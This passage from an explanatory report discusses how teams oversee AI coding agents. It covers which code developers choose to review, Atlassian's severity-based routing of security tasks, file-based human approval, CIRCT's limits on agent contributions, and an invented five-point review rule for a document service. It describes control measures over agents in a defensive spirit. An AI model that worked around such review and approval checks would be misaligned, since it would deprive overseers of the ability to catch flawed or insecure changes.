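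Trained developers may face a similar problem, even though they can read the code. If more than two thirds of them think line-by-line review can't keep up, they have to choose which parts to read. For the document service, a developer with an hour for the review should read the access rule, the code that enforces it and the tests for refused requests, and leave the page layout to a colleague who can try it on staging.

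### Written rules for review

Leaving these choices to individuals produces uneven results. In the survey of 203 users, differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in how much freedom they gave agents, while differences between kinds of work explained only 2%. One developer might study every line of a change to `can_view`, while a colleague lets the agent finish it alone. A written rule can set a minimum level of review for both.

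Atlassian's *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* describes one such rule for teams that use its task-tracking software. Each morning, an automated process sorts the open security tasks by severity. Low-risk fixes that are easy to reverse go to a coding agent, which opens a pull request. If a task is high-severity or touches critical infrastructure, the process sends a summary to the right engineer before anyone changes the code, while it is still possible to choose a different approach.

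The rule covers only tasks already labelled as security work. The invoice page would be requested as a new feature, so the rule would not cover it, and Siddiq and colleagues' keyword search would have missed it too. A rule based on the code that a change touches would work better. Claude Approvals lets a team set this kind of rule by requiring human approval for particular files.

Some open-source projects restrict which tasks agents may take on. *CHIA* (2026), which presents a framework for running AI agents in hardware research, ran agents on 16 randomly chosen issues from CIRCT, a project that makes tools for designing computer chips. The agents fixed five bugs, but only three of the fixes were submitted. CIRCT's policy on AI use ruled out the other two because they concerned "good first issues", a label that projects usually give to easy tasks for newcomers. The policy limited the number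 of agent-written changes that maintainers had to review, but it depended on contributors to follow it and did not make anyone review the three submitted fixes more carefully.

Neither example comes with evidence that the rule reduced security flaws. A team that wants to write its own could start with something short, such as this invented rule for the document service:

1. Someone other than the person who requested the change approves the plan if it affects `can_view`, the download route, or who can create or turn off a link.
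2. If the agent finds that it needs to change one of these and the plan doesn't mention it, it stops and asks.
3. Before the merge, a person reads the tests for refused requests and confirms that they ran on the final version.
4. Agents have no access to live customer data. If a task needs it, a named person grants it for that task and checks the log afterwards.
5. No one reviews agents' changes to these parts of the code for more than two months in a row.

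The rule lists specific functions and actions because a general rule like "security-sensitive changes need careful review" would leave each developer to decide which changes qualify. The developer who adds the invoice page may sincerely believe the change isn't security-sensitive.
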